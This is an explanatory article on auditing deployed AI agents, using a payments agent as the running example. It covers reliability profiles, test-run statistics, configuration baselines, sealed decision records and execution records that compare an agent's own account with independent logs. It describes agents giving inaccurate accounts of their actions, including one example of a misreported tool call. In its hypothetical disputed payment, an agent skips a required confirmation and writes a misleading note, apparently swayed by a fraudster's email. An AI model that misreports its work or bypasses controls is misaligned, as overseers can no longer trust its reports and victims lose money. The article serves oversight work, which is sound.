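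The draft takes many of these measures from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Narayanan, 2026), which covers 15 models and finds that recent gains in capability brought only small improvements in reliability. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* finds that models' stated confidence has come closer to their actual accuracy, but their ability to distinguish the tasks they will solve from those they won't has not improved consistently. This matters at T3 because an agent that should ask for help "when uncertain" may fail to ask when it most needs to. A specific trigger for asking, such as a changed account number, doesn't depend on that ability.

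A Profile also has a level of assurance. At Level 1, the institution compiles its own documents and settings but runs no tests. At Level 2, it tests the agent, and at Level 3, an independent assessor runs the tests. Autonomy, setting, actions and controls each get their own level, and the Profile's overall level is the lowest of the four. A Level 1 Profile of the payments agent would establish only what the manufacturer believed it had deployed.

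The claim lapses after a fixed period (one month in both of the draft's worked examples), or earlier if a listed change occurs. The list would normally include a new setting, a more consequential type of action, the removal of an important control, a new owner, a new route for delegation, and a change of model or harness that could alter the tested behavior. In one example, a bank's agent investigates failed payments but may not move money. When the vendor releases a new model version, the bank suspends the Profile until it has repeated the tests.

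No institution has yet published a Profile of a real deployment. As a modest first milestone, Hsu and colleagues want two institutions to describe the same deployment in the same words. Even a perfect Profile would not record what the agent did on a particular day.

### 299 runs without a failure

The draft leaves open how many times testers should repeat a test. When a test produces no failures at all, the minimum follows from $(1-p)^n$, the chance that an agent with failure rate $p$ gets through $n$ runs cleanly. To support a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence, testers need enough runs that an agent failing 1% of the time would have at most a 5% chance of passing:

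$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

The manufacturer therefore needs 299 runs without a failure. Showing that the failure rate is below 5% would take 59 such runs, and showing that it is below 0.1% would take 2,995.

An agent that meets the standard can easily fail this test. If its true failure rate is 0.5%, it has a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. The manufacturer could decide in advance to allow one failure, which raises the minimum to 473 runs, but should not repeat the test until the agent passes. An agent with a failure rate of exactly 1% that took the 299-run test every month would have a 46% chance of passing at least once in a year, so a Profile should list the failed attempts too.

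The runs also have to use inputs like those the agent receives in practice. For the rule about bank details, this means 299 invoices with changed details, some from suppliers pressing for payment. If the manufacturer receives two a week, it would need almost three years to collect enough, so it would have to write most of them itself. The agent might recognize the invented invoices as tests.

Testing a few invoice emails many times is a poor substitute for testing many different ones. Suppose 5% of these emails are worded in a way that always makes the agent skip the confirmation. A tester who ran ten emails 30 times each would have a 60% chance of seeing no failure in 300 runs. If the tester ran 299 different emails once each, that chance would be less than one in a million.

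Preparing the test probably costs more than running the model. Software can check whether the agent paid without asking, but people have to set up a test mailbox and payment system and write realistic invoices. At ten minutes each, 299 invoices take about 50 hours. The agent also has to start each run with the same memory, or an earlier run could influence a later one. The manufacturer can reuse the invoices after a change, but if someone has used them to improve the prompt, passing them again is weaker evidence.

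### Which changes require a new test

The 299 runs support a claim about the configuration the manufacturer tested, so a material change requires repeating them. This would be impractical if every change were material. Anthropic altered or restored part of Claude Code on six dates between March 4 and April 20, 2026. A deployer that repeated the test each time would have needed 1,794 runs in seven weeks.

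The draft's criterion, that a change of model or harness matters if it "can alter tested behavior", is hard to apply in advance. Anthropic's limit on the length of replies, for example, looked harmless through weeks of testing. Often the only way to learn whether a change matters is to run the test that the criterion was supposed to make unnecessary. Hsu and colleagues list this among their open questions. They also mention reversing the presumption, so that a Profile expires after a set number of days unless someone renews it based on new evidence. That would at least limit how long an unnoticed change could go untested.

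Quessadda-Vial's Agentic Configuration Management narrows the problem by recording how an agent's parts depend on each other. Every prompt, tool, model and policy has an identity and a series of revisions, and nobody can alter a revision once it exists. Links between revisions record, for example, that an agent uses a certain prompt. A "release baseline" lists the exact revisions in a release.

When someone changes a part, the software marks it as affected, then marks whatever depends on it, and repeats this until there is nothing new to mark. If the manufacturer changed its order-lookup tool, the marks would reach the payments agent and then any month-end process that uses the agent. A rule for each type of link determines whether a mark passes along it and whether the affected part may need a new assessment before anyone uses it. In a test configuration with 13 parts, checking only direct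 dependents found six of the nine affected parts, while following the links to the end found all nine.

Quessadda-Vial ran 27 scenarios on each of three agent frameworks and got the expected results. This is evidence that the software implements the design, but both the design and the expected results come from the same study. Nobody has reported an industrial trial.

A baseline can show which versions made up the approved system and which parts someone should review after a change, but not whether the agent's behavior changed. Correcting a spelling mistake in the policy file would mark the same parts for review as deleting the rule about bank details. The software also can't follow a dependency that nobody recorded, and the design doesn't cover the model's outputs.

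The manufacturer could use these links to decide how much testing each change needs. For example, it could test the agent on 59 of its hardest invoices after every change, and on all 299 after a change to the model, the confirmation rule or the payment tool. The smaller test would almost certainly detect a change that raised the failure rate to 10%, but if the rate rose only to 2%, the agent would still pass that test 30% of the time.

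### A sealed record of each decision

Neither a Profile nor a baseline has an entry for any particular payment. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes one for every action an agent attempts. A policy engine, which is software outside the model, compares the action with the agent's authority and the organization's rules. It then produces a record:

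$$e(a) = \langle \Pi, D(a), \mathcal{C}, R, \chi, \mu \rangle$$

$\Pi$ is the chain of people and agents that delegated the authority for an action $a$, $D(a)$ is the engine's decision on that action, and $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of rules it applied. $R$ records whether the systems that control the network, logins, devices and data carried out the decision. $\chi$ holds identifiers that link the record to related ones, and $\mu$ is a cryptographic seal.

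Tallam gives the example of a bank's agent that acts for a service representative, who acts for a customer. The engine permits only actions that everyone in the chain is authorized to take, so an agent serving one customer cannot access another's account. Because the bank can't easily reverse a transfer, a person has to approve it first.

As part of the seal, each record includes a hash of the one before it. If someone deletes a record from the middle, the hash in the next record no longer matches the record before it. But no later record contains a hash of the last one, so the chain can't reveal its deletion. In 2,000 simulated deletions, a plain chain of hashes revealed 88.2%. Adding a regular signed statement of the latest hash revealed all of them. The manufacturer could send such a statement to its auditor every evening.

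The links between records also let an investigator see when a record is missing, so they won't mistake a gap in the log for a time when the agent did nothing.

So far, Tallam has tested only the policy engine and its records, using simulated agents and controls. The engine took about 5 to 15 microseconds per decision, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. A more serious obstacle is that the full design requires the engine to inspect the agent's plan before the agent acts, and few harnesses allow this. Almost all of them allow the engine to check the final tool call, which may be enough for a single payment.

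These records show who authorized an action and under which rule. An investigator can run the engine again on the recorded inputs and get the same decision, which is generally not true of the model. But the record doesn't show why the model proposed the action, so a foolish payment that the rules permit has a record that looks just like a sensible one's.

Detailed records also create a privacy problem, since the manufacturer would keep a second store of its suppliers' account numbers. Tallam allows the engine to redact fields before sealing the record, but in a dispute about bank details, the account number is the most important fact. Storing a plain hash of it offers little protection, because an eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values and a computer could try them all within minutes.

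A cryptographic commitment works better. The software hashes the account number together with a long random value, which the manufacturer stores separately. An investigator who has the log and the random value can check an account number against the hash, but someone who steals only the log can't find the number by guessing. Hsu and colleagues suggest commitments for confidential test inputs, and the same method would suit payment records.

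### Checking the agent's own account

*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) describes the Agent Execution Record, which includes the agent's explanation of what it did. Vispute and Kadam, who work at Oracle Cloud Infrastructure, illustrate it with an agent that diagnoses database faults. At each step, the agent writes down what it intends, what it observed and what it concludes. It also records each revision of its plan, the reason for the revision, and a final verdict with a confidence level. Because every run uses the same fields, engineers can compare hundreds of runs and check, for example, how often experts disagree with the agent when its confidence is low.

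The reason stated in such a record may not be the cause of the action. Vispute and Kadam acknowledge that an agent may construct a coherent story that doesn't reflect how it reached its decision, or fill in the fields with plausible but empty phrases. They point out that doctors' case notes are also self-reported and are still useful for audits. This is a fair reason to keep an agent's notes, but not to accept them as an explanation of a particular payment.

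An agent's actions are much easier to check than its reasons for them. In the proposed setup, one program copies the messages between the agent and its tool servers, another logs each shell command before it runs, and a third watches for changes to files. The agent can read these logs but not alter them. After each session, another program compares them with the agent's own record and calculates a fidelity score from 0 to 1. The comparison can expose actions that the agent invented, left out or described wrongly. In one example, an agent reports searching the Montreal region when its tool call specified Ashburn.

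The independent logs are also incomplete because none of the three programs monitors the network. If the agent started a script, the logs would show the command but not necessarily every message the script sent. The score also doesn't measure whether the actions were right, so an agent that accurately reported paying a fraudster would score 1.

Vispute and Kadam have tried the design on a fault-diagnosis agent in production, but they call that deployment preliminary and haven't yet published full results. They estimate that the records of a ten-step task take up 25 to 130 kilobytes. At 100 invoices a week, the payments agent would produce less than 700 megabytes a year, so a company of this size has little reason to object to the volume. A bank whose agents handled a million tasks a day could produce 130 gigabytes daily, and would have more reason to keep some records in full and summarize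 the rest.

How long to keep the records is a more pressing choice. By default, the software keeps 50 records and deletes them after 14 days, unless someone marks a record for keeping. The payments agent would fill that quota in half a week, while a supplier might take a month to complain about a missing payment. The AI Act will generally require logs from high-risk systems to be kept for six months, far longer than the default.

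These records are also useful when a model changes. Vispute and Kadam describe mock replay, in which a new model works through an old task and receives the tool results from the original run. The manufacturer could replay last month's invoices and compare the two models' decisions without making any payments. However, if the new model looked up something that the old one never did, the recording would contain no result to return. Mock replay is therefore better for finding differences between models than for measuring a failure rate.

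### One disputed payment

Suppose the manufacturer keeps all four records. In May, the payments agent sends $4,200 to a new account in a supplier's name. Three weeks later, the real supplier asks for its money and says it never changed banks.

| Record | What it contains about the payment | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Reliability Profile | A claim of T3 autonomy, 299 clean test runs from April, and the signature of the head of finance | Whether the fraudster's email resembled any test |
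| Release baseline | The exact revisions of the prompt, policy file and payment limit, including the increase from $1,000 to $5,000 | Whether the provider changed the model without notice |
| Decision record | The clerk for whom the agent acted, the rule that permits payments up to $5,000, and the decision to allow this one | Why the model proposed the payment |
| Agent Execution Record | The agent's note that finance had confirmed the account, and independent logs of a mailbox search, an order lookup and a payment, with no email to finance | Whether the reason in the note led to the payment |

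The investigator could establish within about an hour that the agent never asked the finance team and that its note was misleading. The decision record would list the payment as permitted, because the rule about changed bank details was only in the policy file and the engine never checked it. The manufacturer would need the provider's cooperation, for example through attestation, to rule out a change of model.

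The agent's reason is harder to establish. Suppose the mailbox search returned the fraudster's email, which claimed that finance had approved the new account by phone. The agent may have relied on this claim, or it may have been going to pay anyway and used the claim to fill in the field. The investigator could give the model the same context 100 times with that sentence and 100 times without it. If the model skipped the confirmation 40 times with the sentence and twice without, the sentence would be the likely cause, though about one in 20 of these failures would probably have happened without it. The test also requires the complete text that the model read in May. None of the four designs clearly requires a deployer to keep that text, so the manufacturer would also need a log of the exact requests.

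The disputed payment doesn't prove that the Profile was wrong. An agent that skips 1% of confirmations, and receives two invoices with changed details a week, has a 65% chance of skipping at least one in a year. To find out whether the real rate is higher, the manufacturer would have to check every payment to a changed account since April and count how many the finance team had confirmed.

The head of finance's signature shows who accepted responsibility for the agent, but not whether they knew that the confirmation rule was only a sentence in a text file. Minutes of the approval meeting, or an email about the risk, would be better evidence of what they knew than anything in the four records.
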